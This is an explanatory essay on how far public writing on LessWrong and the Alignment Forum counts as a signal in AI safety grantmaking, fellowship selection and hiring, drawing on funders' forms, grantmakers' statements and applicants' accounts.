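# Public forum writing as a hiring and grant signal in AI safety

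## The forums, the people who decide, and what counts as a signal

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are two linked websites where people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, post essays, experiments and half-finished ideas. Readers vote and comment on the posts. People who want a grant, a fellowship or a job in the field are often told to write there. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs fellows with AI safety mentors, advises prospective applicants to publish blog posts and share their findings "to build a track record and cultivate strong references". Whether this advice is sound depends on who makes the decisions and what they can learn from a post.

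### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006 about how to reason well despite biases. Yudkowsky opened LessWrong as a community blog in 2009. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, and his essays drew readers who cared about both human rationality and AI, which is why the site carries so much writing on AI.

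A first post published on LessWrong has passed only a light filter. Anyone can register, which takes less than thirty seconds according to the site's FAQ. Moderators look at every new post and at each newcomer's first contribution, and they reject some. In its guide for new users, LessWrong warns of "particularly high standards" for newcomers who write about AI, but also tells them not to worry too much, since in many ways the bar is not that high.

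Readers then vote. An upvote means "I want to see more of this", a downvote means the opposite, and the total is the post's karma. A user's own karma is the sum over all their posts and comments, and users with more karma have stronger votes. According to the table of vote strengths by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma, while a "strong" vote ranges from one point for a new user to sixteen for a user with 500,000 karma. Two readers with 25,000 karma each can together add 20 points to a post by strong-voting, as much as twenty newcomers casting ordinary votes. Karma also affects who sees a post, because highly rated posts stay on the front page longer. It measures what regular readers want more of, weighted by their own karma. This overlaps with research quality but is not the same.

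The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a stricter venue for alignment research, which aims to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The two sites share accounts and a database. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. Members can post on the Alignment Forum without review and promote other people's work. In 2021 the team estimated that there were about 50 to 100 members, and the forum's page still gives that estimate.

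A non-member can get a piece onto the Alignment Forum in two ways. One is to post it on LessWrong and hope that a member likes it enough to promote it, after which the author can also answer comments on the Alignment Forum. The other is to submit it directly, which publishes it on LessWrong at once and puts it in a review queue. The administrators aim to decide within three days and to give at least a one-sentence explanation if they reject it. They may take the reaction on LessWrong into account, and discussion there by several members counts in the piece's favour. Each forum keeps its own karma score, and LessWrong marks the Alignment Forum's score with an omega.

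The team built the Alignment Forum partly as a substitute for journals and conferences, and compared its distributed voting to peer review. The comparison is loose, because a single member can promote a post and nobody has to write a referee's report. In 2021 the AI Alignment Forum described its members as researchers at organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, together with their collaborators. Some of these organisations hire safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy was among the field's main funders. A promoted post therefore reaches colleagues of the people who make hiring and grant decisions, and sometimes those people themselves.

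### Who decides

For years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place for an individual to ask for money. It is part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to EA Funds, the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. It is now closing. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers announce that they are stepping back and that about $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. The new fund's launch post went up on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

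This explains why MATS now lists the Transformative AI Fund among possible funders and leaves out the LTFF. The new fund has a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin and covers only AI and its implications. The outgoing managers deliberately chose a different name because they thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Grants are similar in size to the LTFF's, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000. Applications are always open, and the fund is meant to continue the LTFF's practice of considering people who come without an introduction.

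The change of staff matters for anyone using LTFF records to predict future decisions. The LTFF relied largely on part-time evaluators who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations in the field. They may well have known an applicant's posts before the application arrived. It is not yet clear whether a full-time grants team will read the forums in the same way, and the new fund has not yet published its promised quarterly reports.

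Some of the former managers will continue making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors choose whose recommendations to follow. Lightcone Commons' founder, Oliver Habryka, was an LTFF manager and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He expects donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. Yudkowsky is one of the evaluators. The people who run the forum therefore overlap with those who recommend grants in this part of the funding world.

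Much larger sums pass through Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser to donors that was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has directed more than $4 billion across many causes since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its AI programme has made over 570 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*. Individuals as well as organisations can apply to its open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which has rolling assessment.

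MATS, by contrast, gives people mentors and a place in a research programme, and it admits about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Part of the application is common to everyone, and part is specific to a stream, which is one mentor's or mentoring team's share of the programme. Each stream ranks its own applicants, so the person who judges a post may be a researcher in exactly the area the post is about. Safety employers are the most varied group, ranging from safety teams inside AI companies to non-profits such as MIRI and university research centres. An engineering manager at a company and the head of a five-person institute may want different things from public writing.

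### When a post tells a selector something

All these selectors have to choose before they can observe how good someone's research will be. They rely instead on what economists call signals, such as a degree, a test score, a reference or a post. A signal is informative when able people can produce it more easily than others can. If a post takes every applicant a hundred hours regardless of talent, it may show that its author is keen, but it will not separate good researchers from poor ones.

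Suppose 100 people apply, 20 of them are strong, and 12 of those 20 have written a good post. How much the selector learns from a good post depends almost entirely on how many of the other 80 have written one too.

| | Weak applicants rarely have a good post | Weak applicants often have one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a good post | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Weak applicants with a good post | 4 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
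| Strong share of those with a post | 12 of 16 (75%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Strong share of those without | 8 of 84 (10%) | 8 of 56 (14%) |

Without looking at posts, the selector would expect 20 per cent of applicants to be strong. Among applicants with a good post, the share is 75 per cent in the left-hand column but only 27 per cent in the right-hand column, although the strong applicants have done the same work in both. If 48 of the 80 weak applicants had written good posts, their rate would match the strong applicants' 60 per cent, and the selector would learn nothing from a post. In both columns, a selector who shortlists only people with posts misses 8 of the 20 strong applicants.

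Language models could move the forums towards the right-hand column, because they let people post presentable writing that they could not have produced themselves. LessWrong's moderators responded by barring first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Under the 2026 policy, authors must put such text in marked blocks, with an exception for light editing. In the LessWrong discussion of that policy, one moderator said its purpose was to keep posts as the author's own testimony. Grant applications raise the same worry, and evaluators on Lightcone Commons see a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, beside each one. This doesn't prove that posts have lost their value as signals, but evidence from before about 2023 may overstate what a fluent post reveals today.

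### Three ways a post can matter

A post can influence a decision as a work sample, when the selector reads it and judges the reasoning. In that case, the forum is only a convenient place to keep the text, and sending the same text as a private document should work as well. Evidence that a post worked this way would be a selector who discusses its content, or an applicant who succeeded with a post that hardly anyone upvoted.

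A post can also count as a credential. The selector notes that it exists, that it earned high karma or that a member promoted it, and may never read past the title. The selector then relies on the judgement of the forum's voters and members. If credentials matter, then of two equally good posts, the one with more karma or a promotion should help its author more. This is hard to test in practice because better posts tend to get more karma.

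The last way a post can help is by introducing its author to someone who later vouches for them. A reader might leave a comment, write to the author, work with them for a few months and then recommend them. The forums are well suited to this because they can bring a post to many readers. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week for a mailing list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically opened the email. The author's later application may not mention the post, and the selector may know only that a trusted colleague recommends the applicant. Evidence of the post's role would be a referee or employer who first met the applicant through something they wrote.

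The MATS advice about a track record and references covers more than one of these, and so can a single post. But someone who thinks forum writing counts as a work sample should polish one piece, while someone who thinks it helps by making the writer known should spend more time in the comments.

Two other explanations can be mistaken for any of the three. Writing may make people better researchers, through the thinking it forces and the feedback it brings, so that they do better in a work test (a task set by the selector) unrelated to the post. Or the post may have no effect, because people who write good posts often have other advantages, such as research experience and friends in the field, and might have succeeded anyway. The second possibility is serious in such a small community. One commenter on the LTFF's closing notice expected many recipients of its last grants to be friends or former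 colleagues of the people allocating the money.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Published criteria and application forms show what selectors say they want and what information they have when they choose. A field for links shows that selectors could read an applicant's posts, but not that they do, or that a good post outweighs a weak reference.

Payout reports, the lists of grants that funders publish, give more direct evidence of decisions when they include reasons. A grantmaker who writes that an applicant's posts were impressive has at least looked at them. But funders write these reasons for donors after making the decision, and only about successful applicants. The reports leave out rejected applicants with equally good posts, so they cannot show how much a post improves someone's chances. Funders may also explain only some of their grants. The Transformative AI Fund,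 for example, plans to publish representative cases rather than its reasons for every grant.

Selection statistics include people who failed, so they can show whether those with public writing get in more often or do better afterwards. But they cannot show whether the writing contributed unless they also account for ability and connections. First-person accounts can describe a path from a comment thread to a job offer that no form would record. However, successful people are more likely to tell such stories, and they cannot know what would have happened if they had never posted.

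Hiring experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can vary one item in otherwise similar applications or give a public credential to some workers at random. But they mostly study ordinary labour markets, where employers do not know the applicants and have never read the website in question. Their results may not carry over to AI safety, where employers often know the applicants and often have read the website.

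## What grantmakers say and what their forms ask

The fullest public statement of how forum writing can lead to a grant comes from a grantee, not a funder. John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, summarised a rough model that he credited to Oliver Habryka of the LTFF. In this model, a person who wants a grant for alignment research usually needs one of the following:

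- an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy
- a reference from someone the fund managers know and trust
- visible online material that shows the same understanding and strategy, with LessWrong posts and comments as the central example

Wentworth had received a few LTFF grants and knew some of the people making the decisions. He called his advice speculative and said that nobody at the LTFF had endorsed it. Both men had reasons to think well of the forum, since Habryka runs the organisation behind it and Wentworth published most of his research there. The model is a second-hand account of the view of one manager, who was unusually likely to have already read an applicant's posts.

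### Why a newcomer might need posts

Wentworth expected most newcomers to depend on online material, because they rarely have a trusted reference and because strong applications are rare. He thought people wrote to the LTFF as if applying for an academic grant. Habryka told him he wished applicants would write as if they were emailing him about their plans.

Application forms also leave little room for applicants to explain their research. Wentworth argued that alignment research has no agreed methods or even an agreed list of problems, so a researcher has to explain why a problem matters and why a particular approach might work. His own applications took about a day each, which he attributed largely to having already posted that explanation elsewhere.

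Wentworth advises writers to name the key problems and say why they are central, giving examples before the abstract argument. Theorists should sketch a possible experiment, and experimenters should sketch the theory behind their work. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly explain the field's most important problems and how they would solve them got funded. But he was writing when the LTFF was complaining of too few good projects. By 2023 the fund was short of money and had raised its bar, so his guess is probably too optimistic for later applicants.

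In this model, posts matter as work samples, regardless of their karma or whether they were promoted to the Alignment Forum. So a thoughtful comment with three upvotes could be enough.

Under this model, posts can matter only so much, because any one of the three is usually enough. Applicants who have a trusted reference or can make the case in the application may not need posts. Posts help most when nobody at the fund knows the applicant and the applicant can explain a research strategy over several essays but not in a form. This may be true of many applicants, but not all.

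Wentworth did think writing made the other two easier to get. Comments teach an author which explanations work, and posting over a long period creates social connections, though he warned that this is slow, especially for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He said experienced researchers ignore most posts, partly because there are too many to read, and suggested messaging them to ask for feedback. Someone who hopes to gain a referee through the forum therefore has to do more than publish.

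### Rejections and missing track records

Asya Bergal, another LTFF manager, wrote in 2020 that, obvious misfits aside, she rejected applications mainly because she thought the project would not be valuable enough for the long-term future even if the applicant did it well. An applicant might want to answer a question she thought unimportant, or propose a solution when she thought the bottleneck lay elsewhere. Better evidence of ability would not have helped these applicants, and a post could help them only by changing her mind about the plan or by drawing criticism that led them to a better one.

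Less often, she lacked evidence that the applicant would do the project well. In one example, the project was worth funding only if done exceptionally well, and the applicant had no track record in the area and no referee whose judgement she trusted. This is close to Habryka's model, because either a track record or a trusted referee might have solved the problem. Good posts could supply the track record, though she didn't mention posts.

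She also gave an example that the model leaves out, of people who wanted to research a topic but whose earlier research on similar topics did not seem very good. Public writing can therefore count against its author. A manager who finds three weak posts on the same subject has a reason to reject a proposal that they would otherwise have had to judge without them. Someone unsure about the quality of a draft thus has a reason to get private comments before posting it.

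A physicist then asked Bergal how she would judge someone without a background in AI safety. She said she did not expect newcomers to have a track record in the field, and that some of the fund's most valuable grants had gone to smart people moving into it. For applicants with doctorates in other technical fields, she checked whether their work was impressive by the standards of their own field, looked at their academic credentials and heard from their referees. She also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal made sense and to her impression from talking to the applicant.

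Forum posts do not appear in that answer. Wentworth's advice and Bergal's can both be right if they had different people in mind. A physicist with good papers already has a track record that a funder can check, but a self-taught programmer who wants to work on the theory of agency may have nothing to show until they write something. Bergal also set a lower bar for people testing whether the field suited them than for people she already knew who wanted money for specific research, so a published portfolio is less necessary at the start.

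LTFF managers differed in their enthusiasm for independent work done on the forums. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took public questions that December, Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and fund manager, argued that grants could help people whom employers considered too risky to hire. After a funded period of independent work, they would have "a more substantial portfolio to show". But he thought it was hard to do great work alone, and he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit an applicant before funding them to work alone for long. He wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped by providing infrastructure, but that working independently still seemed much worse to him than working at an organisation.

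Another answer in the session was much more favourable to the forums. Asked how they would spend $1 billion, one manager guessed that about $100 million over ten years could go to expanding LessWrong and the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism community, and to paying researchers who worked mainly there. Those researchers would be held accountable through peer evaluation. A second manager proposed endowments, investments in AI start-ups and larger budgets for trusted organisations. These were off-the-cuff answers to a hypothetical question, so they are weak evidence about actual grants. Still, they suggest that an applicant with a long posting history and no employer would have found some LTFF managers easier to persuade than others.

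### How one reader's opinion enters the decision

Such differences could matter because of how the fund scores applications. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like* (2023), the manager in charge of each application scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold, which a shortage of donations had raised from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9 by August 2023.

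Suppose three managers score an application 2, 3 and 3. The average is 2.67, which would have passed at a threshold of 2.5 but fails at 2.9. If the manager who gave a 2 had instead given a 3 because of the applicant's posts, the average would be 3.0 and the application would be funded. The same posts would not change the result for an application with scores of 4, 4 and 5, or for one with three zeros. A manager who disliked the posts could also push a borderline application below the threshold.

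Many applications to the LTFF were probably close to the funding threshold. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 (30 per cent). Linch Zhang, who wrote the 2023 account with Caleb Parikh, described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research but whose proposal did not excite the fund managers. He would view such an applicant more favourably with more signs of dedication, a more substantial track record in relevant areas or indications of exceptional talent. Good posts might provide any of these, but Zhang did not say whether he would look for them in posts, degrees or anything else.

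One of his examples complicates the model from 2021. A student might be working with a fairly prominent AI safety researcher who is excited about the project, and still end up near the borderline because the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. By then, a respected person's recommendation did not settle the matter, and it seems unlikely that a few respectable posts would have.

Zhang and Parikh also made up representative grants to show donors what their money would buy. They described the recipients by their degrees, jobs and recommendations, but not by blog or forum posts. With only $100,000 to spend, they would still fund a few projects, including a year of independent research by a "highly-recommended" computer science graduate with a doctorate. This is weak evidence against the value of posts, because they deliberately gave few details about the applicants. But it does show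 which facts two grantmakers thought of when describing a promising person in a line.

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund had little time to look for an applicant's writing. A manager replying to Zhang (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with roughly 1.5 full-time equivalents of staff. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours and about 880 applications arrive each year, that leaves about three hours for each one, including discussion and correspondence. Reading four long essays by a stranger would take up much of that time. A manager who had already read them on LessWrong would need no extra time. This is one advantage of a public post over a private document with the same text, but only if the manager reads the forum.

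An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity in the same session, said that the funder then had no open applications for direct AI safety research but was still funding some individuals and research groups that it found by other means. The grantmaker did not say what those means were. A widely read post is one way a researcher might come to a funder's attention without applying.

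The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the LTFF, gives similar criteria to Bergal's. Its managers write in *Our grantmaking process* that they favour people with a record of valuable work, especially work related to the application. They are also "very open" to people with no experience in AI safety who have other signals of promise, but do not list those signals. The fund scores applications as the LTFF did, with a threshold likely to be between 2.5 and 3. Its criteria should not count as a second opinion, because by its own account the fund initially shared roughly the same staff with the LTFF, and Habryka is on its team page.

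### What the forms and calls ask for

The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday* quotes an early application form, which gave as one example of a suitable project to spend a few months on an open problem in AI alignment or strategy and "produce a few blog posts or videos". Since the fund was willing to pay for posts, it evidently regarded them as real research output, which makes it more plausible that earlier posts would count as a track record. Its early 2025 call for applications still listed "independent researchers and writers" among the people it frequently funded.

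The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, has different priorities. When EA Funds launched it, they argued that the field has many programmes for developing people but too few organisations to employ them, and that it particularly needs founders. Individuals can still apply. The launch post mentions neither forum writing nor references, and a founder may benefit more from evidence of having run something than from a set of essays. The fund was also hiring a grantmaker, and one of the two qualities it cared about most was knowing the AI landscape well enough to have one's own views. A person with that knowledge might well follow the forums, but the job description does not require it.

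Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, has the most open-ended application. Its four required sections cover what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved and the project's logistics. Applicants can structure their answers as they like, except in the logistics section. A link to a post fits most naturally in the section on who is involved, or in the one on current work if the post sets out the research. Applicants can edit the document after submitting it, so they can add a link to a new post later.

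Habryka's staff read each application on arrival and give it initial ratings of one to five stars. Habryka expects thousands of applications, and the evaluators who then recommend grants do not have to read them all. An evaluator who admires someone's writing can also recommend that person without an application, which ordinary application processes rarely allow. The platform has also taken in recent applications from the LTFF and from Manifund, another funding website, so the same evaluators will see people who first applied elsewhere.

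Public writing has a more explicit role in choosing the evaluators. Habryka introduces several of them by their blogs, and he advises donors who do not already trust any evaluator to spend about ten hours reading and watching their evaluations and debates, along with other things they have written. His description of the process does not mention applicants' posts, though it would be surprising if he gave them no weight.

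Coefficient Giving's public descriptions are less revealing. Eli Rose and Asya Bergal announced its programme to build the field's capacity when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. They described a form with questions about the applicant, the project or organisation, and the activities that needed money, but did not single out posts, papers or references. Bergal had by then worked for both funders, which is a reason to expect them to judge newcomers somewhat similarly. Open Philanthropy also made a separate case for funding technical research, based on the value of machine-learning work on AI systems that might pursue unintended goals. For that programme, it drew on technical advisers, who may have known applicants' work from the forums or from conferences.

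The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly of the donor Jaan Tallinn's money, cannot support individuals unless a charity has agreed to act as their fiscal sponsor and receive the money for them. An unaffiliated researcher therefore needs a sponsor, however much they have written. Under the fund's 2026 call, applicants also normally need a smaller "speculation grant" before the main evaluators will consider them. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the people who approve these grants, some of whom are anonymous. Most applicants without a speculation grant drop out before the evaluation, so over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The call does not mention forum posts.

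In the *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021), the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned applicants that it might disregard an application unless every link was viewable by anyone. A LessWrong post meets that condition automatically, unlike a private document with the wrong sharing settings.

Tom Barnes, a grantmaker, lists giving no references as a common mistake in applications, because claims are hard to verify without a third party to contact. A public post can partly solve this problem by showing that the work exists, but it cannot show how reliable its author is or how much help they had. Barnes also prefers that applicants moving into a new area say plainly that they lack a track record there instead of filling the space with irrelevant material, so a list of loosely related posts could make an application worse.

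The guidance in *Funding Approved Organizer*, a form from the Centre for Effective Altruism, shows how a forum reader might become a referee. The form is for people who organise local groups, not for researchers, so it is only indirect evidence. The funder particularly values references from people whose work and thinking it knows, such as long-standing community members who have given the applicant feedback or otherwise engaged with their work. Someone who has commented carefully on several of an applicant's posts would fit that description. The funder also reserves the right to contact referees it already knows without telling the applicant first, so an author's reputation among regular readers could affect the decision even if the application never mentions the forum.

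Each row below refers only to the text named in the first column, and a full form may have further fields.

| Funder and text | Links to past work | Blog or forum posts | Writing sample | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, example projects in an early form | No mention | Yes, as work a grant could pay for | No mention | No mention |
| EA Funds, launch post for the Transformative AI Fund | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
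| Lightcone Commons, the four required sections | No separate section | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Rose and Bergal, description of Open Philanthropy's form | Only "information about you" | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 instructions on links | Yes, and anyone must be able to open them | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 call | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
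| CEA, guidance on references for group organisers | No mention | No mention | No mention | Yes, preferably from people the funder knows |

These gaps are compatible with Habryka's model, since an LTFF manager who read LessWrong every day did not need a field for posts. They matter more to someone applying to a fund whose staff do not read the forums. That applicant has to link to the one or two posts that bear on the project and explain in a sentence what they show, because the grantmaker may not see them otherwise.

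## What fellowship programmes and employers say and ask

Fellowship programmes and employers can find out more about a person than most funders can. They set tests, hold interviews and question referees, so a forum post is only part of the evidence they have. A post may matter most at the start, when a selector has little more than a CV and a few paragraphs.

### MATS's advice and its application process

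MATS tells applicants on its advice page that mentors want people who learn quickly, do strong research and get meaningful results. It says publications, blog posts and open-source projects can all help show this, without ranking them. In a separate list of community resources, it names LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as good places to share ideas and get feedback. It does not mention karma or promotion. An applicant could build the recommended track record on a personal website, but would probably get less feedback there.

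MATS gives posts less prominence when it explains how it chooses people. In its announcement for summer 2025, MATS said it judged applications mainly on answers to mentors' questions and on relevant research experience. On its application page a few months later, MATS said mentors would rely mainly on what candidates submitted to the mentors' own streams, though they could also see submissions to other streams. This is compatible with the advice page, because a post that reports an experiment is research experience, though a post arguing about when advanced AI will arrive may not be. But much of the decision depends on the answers, which candidates have to write for the application.

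*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, describes one group of 18 mentors, 10 of whom set questions for applicants. The other eight had less information about candidates at that stage, so they may have given more weight to a candidate's earlier work, including any posts.

MATS has since moved the first cut away from the mentors. An unsigned analysis of selection data, which appears to come from MATS (2026), describes the summer 2026 round, with about 2,200 applicants, as the first with a central review. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The change probably weakens the advantage of writers whose posts a mentor already knows, because the mentor may never see an application that fails the central review. Central reviewers cannot read much either, since one 20-minute essay from each of 2,200 applicants would take more than 700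 hours to read.

MATS estimated that its general application for autumn 2026 would take one or two hours. According to *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), whose author won a place in that round, the application consisted of a CV, two medium-length essays and contact details for referees. The essays covered the applicant's past work and thinking about AI safety. Applicants could link to good posts on the CV or describe one in an essay, but they could complete the form without having written any.

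Candidates who passed this stage had about a week for the next one. They chose streams and answered each stream's questions, most often about a research direction that interested them. Candidates on the empirical track also took two tests of about 90 minutes each. One was a coding test about evaluating language model output. In the other, they read about a fictional AI scenario, proposed hypotheses and decided what to follow up first.

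MATS contacts referees directly and sends them questions instead of asking for a letter. Depending on the track and stream, it may also ask for interviews, work tests or writing samples. A candidate might be able to submit an existing post as a writing sample if the stream requires one. At the end, streams and applicants rank each other and MATS makes each successful applicant a single offer, according to its *Frequently asked questions* for the winter 2027 round, which closed on 6 September 2026.

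Reading forum posts may help applicants answer the stream questions even if they have never posted. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, introduced its autumn 2026 stream with a link to a blog post and invited people excited by its research direction to apply. Another stream, on AI systems that scheme against their developers, also used a post to define its projects. Regular readers of such posts start with a better idea of what the mentors care about.

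MATS says it wants strong motivation and signs of technical aptitude or research potential, but does not require experience in AI safety. In its winter 2027 announcement, it said it looked for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. A self-taught programmer who has posted three careful experiments on LessWrong fits that description. However, MATS's description of its ideal applicant for summer 2026 included previous technical research, generally at postgraduate level, or policy research or a suitable background. MATS encouraged people who fell short to apply anyway, but did not say whether forum posts could compensate.

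Fellows who want to stay at MATS for another 6 to 12 months need their mentor's endorsement. MATS has also used double-blind review of their research plans or other programme work. These reviewers don't know whose work they are reading, so a reputation on the forums can't sway them directly.

### Other fellowships

How strongly a programme asks for existing writing depends partly on the type of work. Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, which pairs fellows with senior mentors. Its 2026 calls for two streams, which run for the same months and pay the same stipend, are an unusually clear example. *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* labels links to written samples "highly recommended" and gives blog posts and previous papers as examples. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* makes such links optional and gives only a published paper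 as an example.

The later stages differ in the same way. Screening for strategy candidates depends on the mentor, who may set a work test or ask for writing samples. Empirical candidates take a coding test and then work tests. Strategy research is largely written argument, so a good essay resembles the job. Empirical fellows spend much more time running experiments, and an essay gives little evidence of whether its author can program in Python, the first skill on Constellation's list for that stream.

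Both streams also ask for at least two references, if possible including one from someone in Constellation's network. Posts could help even an empirical candidate get a reference from that network, by leading to work with someone in it.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sets its own task for fellowship candidates, even though its fellows do a lot of writing and it could look at existing essays. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, candidates first send a written submission, and those selected take an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. The next round includes a paid remote work test, and an interview follows. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* has similar stages, with reference checks in the last round. A strong blog may help someone write the application, but they still have to do well on the test.

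SPAR, a programme that matches people with mentors for AI safety research projects, advises policy applicants to gather strong writing samples, for instance by choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper or by starting a blog. It advises technical applicants to work through a training curriculum and do independent research, such as replicating papers. A class paper has no public audience, so for policy applicants the writing itself seems to matter more than where it appeared. Each mentor decides whom to shortlist, and mentors may value the same blog differently.

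Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which fellows work with its staff on safety research. It says it cares much more about the ability to do research than about credentials, and that applicants need no doctorate, previous machine-learning experience or published papers. When it launched the programme, it said it was just as interested in newcomers to the field who could demonstrate exceptional technical ability and a genuine commitment to safe AI. An Alignment Forum post with good experiments could show both, but the programme is unlikely to require one, since it doesn't require published papers.

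| Programme | Writing in the application | References | Tests and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Two essays, then answers for each stream; some streams may want writing samples | Yes, contacted by MATS | Coding and research-judgement tests on the empirical track; interviews |
| Astra, strategy and governance | Links to existing writing "highly recommended" | At least two | Work tests or writing samples, depending on the mentor; interview |
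| Astra, empirical | Links to existing writing optional | At least two | Coding test, work tests, interview |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | Written application | Checked in the last round | Reasoning assessment, paid work test, interview |

Neither MATS nor Astra requires a forum post, though advice to post is easy to mistake for a requirement, especially in a community where many successful people write online. The Astra strategy stream comes closest to requiring one, but it accepts a previous paper in place of a blog post. As with grants, posts therefore help most when applicants have no other finished work to show.

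### Marius Hobbhahn on both sides of the job market

Marius Hobbhahn applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 and got none of them. He was doing a doctorate in machine learning and had read widely about AI safety. He assumed he would find a position easily because people kept saying that the field needed researchers. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and ran its hiring. He published *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* in a personal capacity in 2023, after conducting perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year.

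He reached the final stages at more than one organisation. In one late interview, he could not answer some detailed questions about the alignment problem and knew at once that he would be rejected. He says the experience made him think harder about the problem and change his research plans. He thinks the employers chose correctly every time, because the people they hired were clearly better suited to the jobs.

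Hobbhahn's main advice is to get good at the work and then provide "legible evidence", meaning evidence that an employer can easily check. He compares two imaginary candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Both have a decent background in machine learning and interesting ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project, published the code and written a report. The employer can judge this candidate's skills much more accurately, and can see that they finish what they start and probably enjoy the work. Hobbhahn thinks the project makes a huge difference to the employer, even though three months is short compared with the five or so years of education that both candidates have.

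The report in this example could be a forum post, but most of the post's value would come from the project. Hobbhahn suggests putting work on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or doing a MATS project with a mentor in the area. He is wary of people who join many projects to be more visible but contribute little, and he thinks a network helps only a bit. By this standard, one replication with working code would help someone seeking an interpretability job more than ten essays about AI risk.

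However, several people or organisations had asked him to apply for a position or help with a project, and they almost always mentioned one of his public blog posts as the reason. The posts attracted this interest before he had applied and without a referee. He does not say whether these approaches led to job offers. The 2022 applications led to none, so his posts did not make up for a weak interview.

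Hobbhahn's belief that hiring in the field is mostly fair deserves some caution. He based it partly on who got the jobs, and it is easy to find reasons for a decision once it is known. He could also see how the people he hired turned out, but not how the people he rejected would have done. His account of his own hiring criteria is more reliable. He mainly wanted to know whether a candidate had already done good work similar to the job.

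### A CV against ten hours of work

Hobbhahn originally told readers that a rejection without an interview meant they clearly weren't ready and should build skills for about six months. A MATS mentor objected in the comments. He had found screening CVs very noisy after reading many of them, and thought it was easy to overweight credentials and other conspicuous achievements. His MATS applicants also completed a ten-hour work task, and he said he learned vastly more from it than from a CV. He accepted many candidates who looked mediocre on paper and rejected others who looked good.

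The mentor is almost certainly Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, because Hobbhahn credited "Neel" for the correction when he softened his advice to "might not be there yet", and Nanda ran a MATS stream with its own application. Nanda was speaking about that stream, not about hiring at Google DeepMind.

Nanda compared the task with a CV, not with a post. A CV may list only a post's title, but the post may show how its author designed an experiment and handled an awkward result. A selector who reads the post learns some of what the task would show. If the selector doesn't read it, the post is only a credential, and Nanda's complaint about credentials applies to it. Posts may therefore help most as credentials at the stage he considers least reliable.

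In the 2025 application, Nanda asked candidates to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up with a summary. They could submit existing interpretability work instead, but he held it to a higher standard, which makes sense because someone may have spent months on it and had a great deal of help. A post could therefore replace the task if it was better than what he would expect from 12 hours' work.

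After the task, the best 32 or so candidates went on to a paid five-week online phase, which ended in a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight of them then joined the main programme. He still described his assessment of people's potential as very noisy.

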